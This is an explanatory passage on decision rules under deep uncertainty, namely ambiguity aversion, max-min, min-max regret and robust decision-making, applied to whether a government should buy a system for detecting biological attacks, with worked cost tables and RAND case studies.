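Aversion to unknown odds, or *ambiguity aversion*, is a separate preference. In a thought experiment by the economist Daniel Ellsberg, people bet on the color of a ball drawn from either an urn with equal numbers of red and black balls or one with an unknown mixture. Many prefer the known mixture whichever color they bet on, although they have no reason to think either color is more common in the other urn. A government with the same preference might give extra weight to higher estimates of *p*. If it weighted the 3% case at 70% instead of 50%, it would value the example system at $103 million a year instead of $45 million.

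The *max-min* rule takes this to its limit by choosing the option with the best worst case. Attacks do the most harm when *p* is highest, so the choice depends only on the highest value the planner thinks possible. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), which covers economic models of climate change, says the rule's results are often too conservative. It also describes *min-max regret*, which picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice the planner could have made knowing the truth.

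| Choice | Net value per year, *p* = 0.1% | Net value per year, *p* = 3% | Average if equally likely | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No system | $0 | $0 | $0 | $190 million |
| Two thirds of the system | −$67 million | +$127 million | +$30 million | $67 million |
| Full system | −$100 million | +$190 million | +$45 million | $100 million |

Expected value and max-min both favor the full system here. Min-max regret favors a system about two thirds the size, if costs and benefits shrink in proportion to size. The smaller system is worth $15 million a year less on average, but it avoids the largest mistakes.

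### Robust decision-making

*Robust decision-making* is a method for finding choices that do tolerably well under many assumptions, instead of the best choice for a single forecast. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how it works at RAND. Analysts start with a plan and run a model of it under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions. They then look for what the failures have in common, change the plan to address it, and test the new version.

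In one case, a California water agency's plan became too expensive in about 120 of 200 simulated futures. This happened only when less rain fell, less water soaked into the ground, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. If the agency kept the same early investments but checked the gap between supply and demand every five years, and corrected it when necessary, the plan failed in only about 30 futures. The managers could see that this was an improvement without agreeing on a climate forecast.

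Another case, closer to biological attacks, is the 2007 debate in Congress over whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. Lempert and colleagues varied 17 uncertain quantities and found that two mattered most: the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, and how much of the uninsured losses a future Congress would pay. Official analyses had assumed that Congress would pay none of the uninsured losses after an attack, and this assumption led them to conclude that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. The guarantee would save taxpayers money at almost any other level of payment.

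A small version of this analysis for the example system gives the break-even probability under nine combinations of *s* and *B*.

| Share caught | *B* = $25 billion | *B* = $50 billion | *B* = $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.8% | 4.4% | 2.2% |
| 20% | 2.2% | 1.1% | 0.55% |
| 30% | 1.5% | 0.73% | 0.37% |

If *p* could be anywhere from 0.1% to 3%, no combination of response quality and share of attacks caught makes the system worthwhile over the whole range. With a good response and a high share caught, it pays for itself over most of the range. If it catches only 5% of attacks, it is worthwhile only with an excellent response and a *p* above 2.2%. A planner who cannot narrow down *p* can still make the decision much safer by improving the response or measuring *s*.

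Mengesha and colleagues applied similar methods to AI crises, including biological ones. They rated government capabilities against varied scenarios and found that the ability to mobilize institutions and act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most decision rules. If this result holds, governments could begin preparing before they agree on probabilities. So far the team has rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and considers the rankings tentative. Its "no-regret" rule tests whether a capability would help without serious side effects, but not whether the money would do more good elsewhere.

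That omission points to the main objection to precautionary reasoning, which is that it can justify almost anything. Nobody can prove that *p* is below 3%, and the same is true of many other threats. Spending $110 million a year on each of 1,000 such threats would cost a government $110 billion a year. Whoever chooses the range of probabilities can largely determine the conclusion, especially under a rule that considers only the worst case.

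Worst-case reasoning favors buying the system when the planner applies it only to attacks, but can lead to the opposite decision when it also covers false alarms. Suppose the planner cannot rule out one mistaken $5 billion mass response every 20 years. At that rate, the example system would lose $60 million a year even if *p* were 3%, and a planner using max-min would reject it.

Robust decision-making is less open to this objection when the planner compares rival uses of the same budget and includes the harm each could do. The planner should also have to defend the range of *p* before seeing which purchases it supports. The planner would then compare a sensor network with drug distribution, DNA screening and hospital surveillance under the same assumptions, and some of those alternatives would still be useful if *p* turned out to be 0.1%.
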